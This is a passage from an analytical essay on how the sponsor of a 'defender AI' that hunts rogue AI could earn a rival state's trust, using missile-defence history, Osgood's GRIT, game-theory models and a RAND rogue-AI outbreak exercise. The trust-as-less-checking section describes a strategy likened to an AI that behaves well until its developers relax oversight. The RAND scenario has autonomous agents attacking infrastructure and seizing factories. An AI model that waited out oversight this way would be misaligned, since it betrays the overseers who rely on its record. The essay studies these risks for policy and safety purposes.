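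Russia's case against the shield had weaknesses too. OSW found that most of the countermeasures Medvedev announced, such as new missile deployments, were already part of Russia's modernisation programme. If so, Moscow was using the shield as an excuse as well as worrying about it, and the Americans had reason to doubt that any guarantee would have changed Russian behaviour.

#### The cancelled fourth phase

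On 15 March 2013 the Pentagon dropped the fourth phase of the EPAA, its missile defence plan for Europe. *U.S. Announces EPAA Phase IV cancellation* (2013), a post on the technical blog Mostly Missile Defense, called the phase's SM-3 IIB interceptor "the single greatest source of Russian objections" to American missile defence. Dropping it looked like the concession Moscow had wanted.

American officials denied that cancelling the SM-3 IIB interceptor, the fourth phase of their missile defence plan for Europe, was a concession to Russia. They said that cuts by Congress had delayed it until at least 2022 and that the money would do more good against North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Shifts Gears on Missile Defense*. The interceptor existed only on paper, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had already recommended dropping the fourth phase. A greedy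 government would have had nearly the same reasons to cancel it as a benign one. Suppose that 90% of benign governments and 80% of greedy ones would have done so. A rival that had thought the government 30% likely to be benign would then have raised that estimate only to about 33%.

The administration could have made the signal stronger by presenting the cancellation as a sacrifice for Russia's sake, but this would probably have been hard to defend at home. Nineteen House Republicans objected to the decision even without that explanation. The Pentagon was also adding 14 interceptors in Alaska, which brought the planned total there and in California to 44. China, which was not involved in the European dispute, complained that the new interceptors would deepen antagonism.

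Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, responded that the causes for concern remained but that Russia welcomed further talks. In April, Obama sent Putin a letter. The Moscow Times' *Obama 'Seeks Missile Defense Deal' With Putin* (2013), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that Obama had proposed a legally binding agreement to exchange information and confirm that neither side's programmes threatened the other's forces. Obama could have signed this without the Senate, which was unlikely to approve a treaty limiting missile defences. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Trade Missile Defense Offers* quotes a Russian diplomatic source who thought Moscow "could well accept" it. But when Putin replied in May, he still asked for a legal guarantee that the interceptors would not threaten Russia's missiles.

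### How far the comparison holds for a defender AI

The United States and Russia argued for years about whether Iran was dangerous enough to justify a missile defence. Lavrov's idea of agreeing on criteria for the threat is worth reviving. A sponsor and its rival could settle in advance what evidence would show that a rogue AI was loose and how large a response it would justify. They might find it easier to agree than Washington and Moscow did, who disagreed partly because Iranian missiles worried Washington much more than Moscow. A rogue AI could damage both the sponsor and its rival.

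A rival has more reason to worry about growth in a defender AI than in a missile defence. When the Pentagon cancelled the SM-3 IIB, Russia had known about it for several years and it was still at least nine years from deployment. The sponsor of a defender AI could install a much more capable version in a day, so the rival would be wise to ask for criteria like Medvedev's that apply to every version, such as a maximum number of foreign computers that the defender may enter per day.

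The ABM Treaty could be verified because satellites could count interceptor launchers and see which way large radars faced. Satellites cannot inspect software, so this kind of verification would not work for a defender AI. A software violation comparable to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk might never be discovered, and if it were, the two sides would have no physical structure to argue about.

Putin could stay calm in 2001 because Russia expected its missiles to get through, so it did not have to trust Bush. A rival of a defender AI may also lack that kind of protection. It could try to build comparable protection by keeping its most important controls off the network, with backups that no intruder can reach, and it would then need less reassurance from the sponsor. Many countries that depend on foreign software and cloud services could not do this quickly.

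The rival could have more evidence about a defender AI than Moscow had about missile defences. Interceptors stay in their silos unless war comes, so the Russians had no record of their use and had to reason from maps and budgets. A defender AI would work every week on real computers, and each time it entered the rival's networks, the rival would have a chance to check what it did there.

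## Can trust be built through small reciprocal steps?

A rival that checks a defender AI's conduct every week could gradually come to trust the AI's sponsor. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar process for the Cold War in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the first takes a larger step.

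Osgood expected rivals to answer conciliatory steps because they already answered each other's arming. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told a student disarmament group that the great powers' habit of responding to each other's moves, which drove the arms race, also offered some hope of reversing it.

### Osgood's rules

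Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes several rules from Osgood's book, and he added others in later writings. For the side that begins, the main ones are:

- Announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The Pentagon did the reverse in 2013, when it cancelled an interceptor that Russia feared and denied that this was a concession.
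- Carry out the step on the announced date, even if the rival has promised nothing.
- Invite a reply without demanding one. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article of 1965, counts a step as genuine only if no demand comes with it.
- Choose steps that the rival can check.
- Keep the means of defence. Osgood's 1980 version of the rules put much more weight on protecting the side that begins in case the other takes advantage.
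- Take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
- Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival does not answer at once or tension rises elsewhere.
- Vary the steps between fields such as science, trade and arms, and do not let the rival predict the next one.

The hardest decision is how large to make each step, because a step that is safe to take may well fail to convince the rival. Matthew Bunn, a scholar of nuclear policy, writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that a real change is under way.

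### Why start small?

In Kydd's model, a benign player that distrusts its partner will not risk everything in a single meeting but may take a smaller risk in a trial round. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) found that small opening gestures can also overcome mistrust among several players.

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, studied a game with many rounds and three sizes of step. In each round a "sender" decides how far to trust a "receiver", who either returns the trust or betrays it. Trustworthy receivers always return it, and the others betray it sooner or later. With a defender AI, the rival would be the sender, deciding how many of its networks to open, and the sponsor would be the receiver. These are the payoffs in the basic version, with the sender's first:

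| Trust offered | Receiver returns it | Receiver betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 15 (the receiver has no choice to make) | |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

Suppose one receiver in eight is trustworthy and the sender values each round at three quarters of the one before. A sender that never trusts anyone can expect a total of 96. If it offers high trust at once and gives up after a betrayal, it can expect 91. If it starts low and raises its trust gradually, it can expect about 105, because most untrustworthy receivers reveal themselves at the first step, when the sender has only 4 to lose.

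The main weakness of GRIT is that some untrustworthy receivers return the small step and wait for a larger one. In the equilibrium for these payoffs, three in eleven untrustworthy receivers return the first low offer. When a receiver returns it, the sender raises its estimate that the receiver is trustworthy from 12.5% to about 34%. The sender learns nothing from a second low offer, because every untrustworthy receiver still in the game returns that one too. They betray the sender once it offers medium trust, when betrayal brings them 72 instead of 42.

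A long run of identical small steps is therefore weak evidence, and the rival learns more when the steps grow. But larger steps make betrayal more tempting. Sarah Bidgood, who recommends GRIT for US-Russian relations, notes the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that the strategy does not ensure that a partner who was reliable on small matters will stay reliable as the stakes rise.

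A sponsor can reduce this problem by choosing steps that would require a greedy sponsor to give up much more than a benign one. For example, a sponsor that spies on the rival's military networks would give up a great deal by reporting every entry into them, while one that seldom enters them would give up little.

Starting small can also reduce what the two sides earn together. Kartal and colleagues ran their game with 684 people, some of whom could choose only between high trust and none. The option of starting small raised the players' combined earnings in only one of four versions. In that version, trust brought the sender a fairly low return, and three of every eight receivers were computers that always betrayed the sender's trust. In the other versions, most senders without the option chose high trust anyway, so adding it either made no difference to combined earnings or reduced them.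 In theory, the loss falls on the receiver, which earns less while trust is low, and the sender never does worse for having the option. A rival that already trusts the sponsor moderately may therefore prefer to test it slowly, even if the sponsor loses more from the delay than the rival gains.

### Kennedy's test suspension

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" (Kennedy 1963, *American University Commencement*). He also announced that the Soviet and British leaders had agreed to talks in Moscow on a test ban treaty.

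Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bunn adds that the two sides also made matching cuts to defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear weapons material, and that the exchange continued under President Johnson.

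The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied these months in his article "The Kennedy Experiment". He found that the Soviet Union answered the American steps and then added its own, rather than exploiting them as critics had warned. The Americans then had to reply or let the new mood fade, but if they kept replying they might lose control of the process. By autumn the exchange was stalling. Etzioni attributed this to public hopes that had risen too high for the administration's comfort, increasingly bitter objections from allies such as West Germany, and the approach of an election year.

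The case is weaker evidence for GRIT than the strategy's admirers suggest, because Kennedy risked so little with his opening step. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, both could go on testing underground, and Kennedy could resume if the Soviets did. A greedy American government could easily have made the same announcement. The Soviet replies may also have had other causes. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), a thesis on Khrushchev's policy, considers the nuclear balance, relations with China and Soviet domestic politics as alternative explanations. Both governments had also just been through the missile crisis and had already arranged to talk. Kennedy's announcement may have helped two governments that wanted a treaty begin working towards one, without either learning much about the other's motives.

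It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, with a note that a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it, but this does not show that Kennedy read it.

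### Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts

Gorbachev's first large gesture was much less successful. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, and in 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists set up seismometers near its test site in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

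Gorbachev had announced the halt in advance, kept it up for eighteen months and made it easier to check. But American officials could point out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so it gave up little at first by pausing. They also wanted to continue testing for their own reasons, including the reliability of their weapons. A rival may not reciprocate even a fully convincing step if it doesn't want to make the matching concession. Osgood's rules allow for this by letting the rival respond in a different field, as Khrushchev did with bombers in 1963.

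On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. This step was far more informative than the test moratorium, because the Soviet Union would have needed those tanks for a surprise attack on Western Europe but could manage without them if its aims were peaceful. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed cutting American combat troops in Europe by a fifth, and in 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting their conventional forces.

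This case, too, has rival explanations. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a greedy leader might have wanted to save money on the army. Mearsheimer thinks the West relaxed because Soviet power was collapsing. Western trust had also begun to rise before 1988, partly because of Gorbachev's domestic reforms. Kydd himself identifies the negotiated 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as the first important costly signal. The political scientist Richard Bitzinger asked in the subtitle of a 1994 article whether arms control succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them.

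Bidgood also counts Bush as a user of GRIT. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships, and Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and both governments feared that some Soviet weapons might slip out of central control. This shared danger may explain the speed of Gorbachev's reply as much as trust does. That is encouraging for the sponsor of a defender AI, because rogue AI would also threaten both the sponsor and its rivals.

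### Laboratory tests of GRIT

Experiments can separate the effect of conciliatory steps from everything else that happens between two countries. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed such experiments in the Psychological Bulletin in 1978 and found that they broadly supported Osgood's rules.

In an experiment of this kind, 96 people played a repeated game like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a simulated player. It cooperated half the time at first, then either continued that way or announced a conciliatory policy and followed it, with some retaliation. As expected, people cooperated more with the conciliatory player, even when they chose second and could easily have exploited it.

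Another experiment tested how an opponent's earlier retaliation affected responses to its conciliation. People cooperated more with the opponent's first promises if it had retaliated equally against their attacks than if it had retaliated more harshly or mildly. The difference soon faded, presumably because the opponent never punished people for exploiting its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

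Later experiments let players choose how much to risk as well as whether to cooperate. GRIT helped them build a relationship even when they began without trusting each other. The experimenters concluded that cooperation leads to trust, rather than the other way round.

These findings show how people respond to a player programmed to be conciliatory. Participants never had to distinguish a sincere player from a greedy one waiting for larger stakes, and they risked only small sums. The experiments are therefore some evidence that a rival would reciprocate a sponsor's first steps, but not that it would be right to do so.

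### A sequence for a defender AI

No sponsor has tried GRIT with a defender AI. Osgood's rules suggest a sequence like this:

| | The sponsor's step | What would count as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | For 30 days it reports every entry into computers on the rival's territory within a day. | The rival names an office to receive the reports and says which ones its own records confirm. |
| **2** | It tells software makers about 50 flaws in programs that the rival's banks and hospitals use. | The rival discloses some flaws too, or shares traces of rogue AI that it has found. |
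| **3** | It promises that no version of the defender will enter the rival's energy networks uninvited. | The rival searches those networks itself and shares the results. |
| **4** | It gives the rival's engineers its rogue AI detector to examine. | The rival invites the defender into one civilian network. |
| **5** | It places some of its AI chips in a neutral country as a deposit. | The rival issues a standing invitation to more networks. |

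The first step leaves the defender at full strength, and the sponsor can end it after a month. The rival can compare the reports with entries it has detected itself, so a greedy sponsor that hides its spying runs some risk of being caught from the start. The rival's replies are useful to the sponsor but don't have to match each step exactly. Sharing traces of rogue AI, for example, would count as a reply to the first step.

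Two of Osgood's rules need changing. He wanted the next step to be unpredictable to the rival, but a government may mistake a sudden change in a foreign system's behaviour for an attack, so the sponsor should describe the whole sequence at the start. He also wanted publicity. The sponsor can announce publicly that it will report the defender's entries, but should send the reports privately, because a rogue AI could use them to work out where the defender has been.

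A sponsor should not announce a step until it is sure it can complete it, because in the *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* model, a gesture that becomes public can lock the two sides into either conflict or peace.

#### When to stop

If the rival doesn't reply, the sponsor could still take the second step, since Osgood advised persistence. After that, it should keep both steps in place but take no larger risks. If the rival abuses a step, for example by passing the reports to hackers who attack the defender, the sponsor should suspend that step, explain why and leave the others in place. The experiment on retaliation suggests that the response should be proportionate.

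The rival also needs a rule for when to stop. An unreported entry into a hospital's network might be a mistake that the sponsor can explain. But an unreported entry into an energy network after the third step would break an explicit promise, and the rival should then close its networks until it knows what happened.

The sponsor also has to prepare for success. Washington held back in 1963 partly because its allies objected and public hopes had risen too high. Horowitz warned that conciliatory steps could frighten people who depended on the arms race for their living, such as weapons factory workers. Hackers and contractors who work on the sponsor's offensive cyber operations might resist disclosing software flaws for the same reason. The sponsor would do well to agree on the first few steps with its agencies and allies before announcing any.

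Some scholars doubt that rivals can overcome suspicion in this way. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* describes Aaron Hoffman's contrast between step-by-step tests and an institutional method of building trust. The deposit in the fifth step moves towards the institutional method, because it would still restrain a greedy sponsor that had copied the first four steps.

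### Can the steps keep up with the defender?

Suppose that a benign sponsor is 1.5 times as likely as a greedy one to take each step. If the rival starts with a 0.3 probability that the sponsor is benign, that probability rises to 0.39 after one step, 0.76 after five and 0.83 after six, which is above the threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example. At one step a month, six steps take half a year, and by then the sponsor may have replaced the defender with a much stronger one.

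The threshold would also have risen. If the rival's loss from wrongly tolerating a greedy sponsor doubles every three months as the defender grows more powerful, that loss grows from 8 to 32 in half a year, and the threshold reaches 0.94. The rival's belief reaches the rising threshold only after 13 steps, more than a year after the start. If the loss doubles every seven weeks or faster, the belief never reaches it.

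Even this treats the steps as independent signals. If a greedy sponsor copies either every step or none, the rival's belief stays at 0.39.

Making each step larger than the last helps with both problems. Suppose that benign sponsors are 1.2 times as likely as greedy ones to take the first step, 1.5 times as likely to take the second, twice as likely to take the third and three times as likely to take the fourth. Four steps are then enough to raise the rival's belief that the sponsor is benign from 0.3 to 0.82. The belief is only 0.44 after the first two, so most of the trust comes from the last two steps, which are the hardest to take.

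Weekly steps by the sponsor would add little to the rival's trust if they came faster than the rival could check them. The sponsor can disclose software flaws or change the defender's permissions in a day, but the rival may need months to discover an intrusion that the sponsor failed to report.

A better solution may be to slow the defender down. The sponsor could promise not to field a stronger version until the sequence is complete, with an exception for a rogue AI outbreak that both sides have confirmed. A greedy sponsor would lose part of its growing advantage by pausing, so the pause would give the rival evidence about the sponsor's motives. The pause would endanger a benign sponsor if rogue AI kept improving in the meantime. The sponsor can avoid some of that danger by starting early, while the defender is still weak and the rival's threshold is low. A company can also start with a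 unilateral step, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

### Trust as less checking

A rival that had to check every entry by the defender for years would need a large staff. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, define trust as a way to reduce this kind of work: the more people trust a partner, the less often they check what it has done.

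Perret and colleagues compared five strategies in a simulated population whose members copy whatever has worked for others. One strategy always cooperates and another always defects. A third, tit-for-tat, gives up some of its payoff to check the partner's last action in every round, then copies that action. A fourth, trusting strategy starts like tit-for-tat but checks only occasionally once the partner has cooperated often enough. If it catches the partner defecting, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The fifth exploits this trust by cooperating until the checks become rare and then defecting. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. A rival might fear this from the defender AI itself as well as from its sponsor.

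Despite the exploiters, the trusting strategy was the most successful of the five in the Prisoner's Dilemma when checking moderately reduced a player's payoff. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies together also increased cooperation there. It made much less difference in stag hunts, where players have little reason to betray a cooperative partner.

Occasional checks work in this model because the players meet many times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperative partner earns 1 per round and betraying one earns 2. The game lasts about 50 rounds, and the trusting player checks only occasionally after the first three. If it checks a quarter of the time, an exploiter gains about 8 on average after turning on it, compared with 47 from continuing to cooperate. If it checks only 4% of the time, the exploiter gains about 43, almost as much as from cooperating.

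Checking less can also prevent quarrels over honest mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. A trusting player checks less often, so it misses some mistakes and doesn't retaliate for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust increased cooperation the most when players made mistakes in 2–3% of their actions. A defender AI that searches millions of computers will sometimes enter one without good reason, and a rival that retaliated every time would soon end the exchange.

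But a greedy sponsor might need only one betrayal. If a single attack were worth 50 instead of 2, it would outweigh all 47 rounds of cooperation, even if the rival discovered it immediately. The rival can therefore check ordinary commercial networks only occasionally, since one breach there does limited harm, but it should keep checking every entry into its power grid and military systems. Perret and colleagues also assume that a partner's behaviour follows a fixed strategy, whereas a sponsor can replace its defender overnight. After each replacement, the rival should go back to checking everything for a while, because the good record belongs partly to the old system.

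## How do rivals interpret signals in experiments and simulated crises?

Trial rounds and graduated steps build trust only if the rival interprets the sponsor's actions sensibly. In laboratory games and surveys, people often respond to peaceful signals with more suspicion than theory predicts, and they can mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. In a simulated outbreak of rogue AI, American participants could not decide whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner until they knew who was responsible.

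### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. The game has a trial round and a main round. Each of the 18 sessions had 24 to 43 games with randomly chosen partners.

At the start of each game, the computer made each player benign or greedy. It told players their own type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The main round had the payoffs given earlier for Kydd's model, rescaled so that the best result earned $1 and the worst earned nothing. The trial round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the main round's to twice as much. After the trial, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and stated how sure they were. A correct guess earned $0.50.

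These conditions favoured cooperation. According to the model, benign players should cooperate in the trial round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Two benign players should always cooperate in the main round under 14 of them. The players fell well short of this:

| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two benign players cooperate in the main round, with a starting trust of two thirds and equal stakes in both rounds | 100% | 54% |
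| Two benign players cooperate in the main round, with a starting trust of one third and trial stakes of 80% or 100% | 100% | 20–40% |
| A benign player cooperates in the trial round when this would pay | 100% | 57% |

The model did predict the direction of the effects. Benign pairs cooperated most often when the trial's stakes were moderate. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the trial were benign when it was worth a fifth of the main round, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice the main round. Players also drew stronger conclusions from riskier cooperation. But too few benign players took the first step, and those who saw their partner take it often remained doubtful. Low starting trust also made success much rarer, contrary to Kydd's expectation.

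Yoder and Haynes think many players assumed the worst. With a starting trust of two thirds and a trial worth 60% of the main round, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the trial and $0.65 by defecting. Many still defected in situations like this, and they were worse at judging their partners. When their partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for players who had cooperated. Dislike of risk may explain some of the defections, but it would not explain the poorer guesses. Confusion is also an unlikely cause, since players behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the beginning.

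Other players took the risk and judged their partners well. Yoder and Haynes therefore reject offensive realism as a theory of how rational states must act. They think it may still describe how some leaders behave, such as those in the first Trump administration, which was highly confident that China was hostile while experts disagreed.

Students playing for about a dollar are a poor substitute for governments. Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced officials might follow the theory more closely. But the students also had an easier task, because they knew the payoffs and the exact odds that their partner was benign, both of which a government judging a defender AI has to estimate.

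If officials behave at all like these players, some benign rivals will reject even a good first offer from a sponsor. In Kydd's model, a refusal in a well-designed trial proves that the rival is greedy. But suppose benign rivals refuse 43% of the time, as the benign players did, and greedy ones refuse 80% of the time. A sponsor that initially saw a 50% chance that its rival was benign should lower that estimate only to 35% after a refusal, and it may be worth making another offer.

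### When suspicious officials decide

Officials who judge a foreign sponsor usually have an opinion of it already, unlike the laboratory players, who had no history with each other. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments on the American public, set around the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to study how such opinions affect the way people read costly signals. People tended to accept signals that fitted their existing beliefs and dismiss those that did not. The people who most needed reassurance changed their minds least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

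An example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that one official in the rival's government initially puts the probability that the sponsor is benign at 0.7, and another puts it at 0.3. Both then see a signal that 90% of benign sponsors would send. If both officials think that 20% of greedy sponsors would also send it, their estimates rise to 0.91 and 0.66, and the gap narrows. But the more suspicious official may think that greedy sponsors are good at faking and that 60% of them would send the signal. That official's estimate rises only to 0.39, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.52.

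How much this matters depends on how the rival's government makes decisions. Suppose three officials must decide whether to tolerate a benign sponsor's defender, and each is as likely to accept as the benign players in the trial were to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them. The officials would accept about 60% of the time if a majority is enough, but just under 20% of the time if any one of them has a veto. Real officials influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a veto always gives the most suspicious official the most power.

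A sponsor facing such a veto should rely less on signals that the rival must interpret generously. If the rival's own engineers can test a limit on the defender, a suspicious colleague has less reason to assume that the limit is fake. A limit also reduces the confidence that even a suspicious official needs. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that successful signalling requires knowing something about the recipient's outlook, so a sponsor needs to find out which agencies in the rival's government will examine the defender and what evidence they would accept.

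The survey respondents were ordinary Americans, who had no intelligence reports and no responsibility for the outcome. Officials have better information, but they may have built careers on a particular view of the rival, so they could be either more or less open to persuasion.

### How Chinese commentators read American defensive AI

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave large American companies and the Linux Foundation limited access to the model for "defensive security work". Chinese reactions to Mythos suggest how a rival might interpret an American system that its maker presents as defensive, although Mythos does not hunt rogue AI.

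Some reactions translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* were sympathetic. An opinion piece in the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision not to release the model to everyone. An anonymous security researcher thought it was sensible to let large companies check their own systems first. But a sister publication of GeekPark joked that Anthropic could now collect "protection money" from companies that shared its values. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC objected that Chinese companies were shut out. Banks, hospitals and power companies in China use much of the same open-source software as those abroad, so they could remain exposed to flaws that Glasswing's members had already fixed.

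Chinese officials focused on what Mythos could do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that officials also worried privately that Mythos could become an offensive weapon.

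Others questioned whether the United States could be a defender. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) complained that an article about AI and cyberattacks by Michael Sulmeyer, a former American defence official, had cast the United States as the "so-called defender". In 环球网's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026), the scholar Wang Yiwei compared American warnings about Chinese AI to a thief crying "stop thief", and pointed to the American military's use of AI in its war with Iran.

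Some of these critics had reasons to exaggerate. The founder of the Chinese security company 360 called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and warned that American organisations would see into Chinese networks while China could not see into theirs. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* explains that 360 had a rival system to promote, which it also described as a tool for finding flaws and improving defence. The reaction still resembles what the security dilemma would predict, with each side building similar systems and calling its own defensive.

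An American sponsor of a defender AI can answer some of these objections more easily than others. It cannot quickly change its country's military record, but it can tell Chinese and American software makers about flaws at the same time. It may also find some agreement with China about rogue AI. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a framework that lists loss of control as a core risk of AI. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called AI-related cyber risks a common challenge that needed rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She was rejecting British warnings about Chinese hacking, which she said would not help mutual trust.

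### How one misread action can start a lasting conflict

Even a rival with an open mind may be wrong about what the sponsor did. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's aims or strength, and misperception is an imperfect view of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or how much it currently trusts you. For example, most Americans thought Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan fitted the existing arrangements, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

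In the model, two players take turns to move first. Greedy players are always hostile, and a benign player prefers peace if it expects peace in return. A peaceful action sometimes looks hostile, but a hostile action never looks peaceful. Suppose a benign player gets 1 from mutual peace, 0.5 from being hostile to a peaceful partner, −1 from being peaceful towards a hostile one, and 0 if both are hostile. Each player initially believes there is an 80% chance that the other is benign, and 5% of peaceful actions look hostile. A player moving first will then act peacefully as long as it puts the chance that the other is benign at about 53% or higher.

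If both sides are benign but the rival misreads the sponsor's very first action, the conflict develops like this:

1. The rival sees hostility, which is rare from a benign sponsor and certain from a greedy one. Its belief that the sponsor is benign falls from 0.8 to 0.17, and it becomes hostile.
2. The sponsor sees a hostile rival and doesn't know why. The rival may be greedy or may have misread the sponsor, or the sponsor may be misreading the rival. Its belief falls to 0.28, and it becomes hostile too.
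3. The rival now expects hostility from a sponsor of either type, so it learns nothing from seeing more of it. Neither side ever tries peace again.

The outcome is much better if the sponsor can see that the rival misread its action. The sponsor then understands why the rival was hostile, still believes the rival is probably benign, and keeps acting peacefully. The next time the sponsor moves first, the rival has a 95% chance of seeing its action correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two benign players in this version eventually settle into peace.

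#### Rarer mistakes do more damage

Making such mistakes much rarer may reduce conflict only slightly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider players that know how the other side last acted but not how a quarrel began. These players fall into conflict after a misreading, then try peace again at regular intervals, because a long quarrel eventually gives little evidence of who is greedy. With the payoffs above and 5% of peaceful actions misread, they try peace again every seven rounds and spend about 18% of rounds in some conflict. If only 1% are misread, a hostile-looking action is much stronger evidence of greed, so they wait 30 rounds before trying peace again and still spend about 14% of rounds in conflict.

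If a sponsor makes its defender more accurate, the remaining errors may therefore do more harm to the sponsor's reputation. The two governments could reduce this harm by agreeing in advance to meet at fixed intervals and resume cooperation on a small scale, whatever has happened since the last meeting.

The model simplifies real rivalry in two ways that matter for a defender AI. Its players care only about the present round, so they have no reason to accept one bad result for the sake of later peace. They also recognise every hostile action, whereas a real rival may never discover a greedy sponsor's secret intrusion.

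#### A defender that arrives unannounced

Suppose a benign sponsor's defender finds a rogue AI in the rival's telephone network and erases it without telling anyone. The rival's engineers discover that foreign software broke in and deleted something. They cannot tell what it deleted, because the defender destroyed the evidence that would have justified the intrusion. The rival's intelligence service then breaks into the sponsor's data centres to find out more. The sponsor's officials may not know that anyone noticed their defender, so the break-in looks to them like an unprovoked attack on the system that protects them.

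Each government thinks it is responding to the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence." They suggest that misperceptions may be especially likely when actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations, and when the groups share little history or culture. A defender AI working across the networks of two rival powers would often operate under both conditions.

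The sponsor could prevent this quarrel by notifying the rival just before or after the defender enters, and by keeping a sealed copy of whatever it erases. A greedy sponsor might send the same notices, so they would reveal little about intentions. They are meant to ensure that both sides know about the same event. The rival can help by complaining before it retaliates, so the sponsor learns that the rival has seen something it considers hostile. But each complaint reveals what the rival can detect, which is useful to a greedy sponsor. The rival could reveal less by waiting a few days before complaining about less serious entries.

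A sponsor should also be careful about blaming its AI for a mistake. According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, research suggests that national security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft. They may retaliate to punish a rival for leaving lethal decisions to a machine. Erasing a program is less serious than killing people, but a sponsor that says its defender acted alone may still make the rival angrier. It would do better to name a person responsible for the decision and explain what that person will change.

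### RAND's simulated outbreak

Officials would have to interpret signals under much worse conditions if a rogue AI were already spreading. Smith and colleagues explored this in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, which they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour exercise simulated a meeting of senior American officials who had to advise the president. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior government leaders, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations.

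In the first turn, a massive cyberattack struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occurred around the world. The participants did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, one week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

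The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

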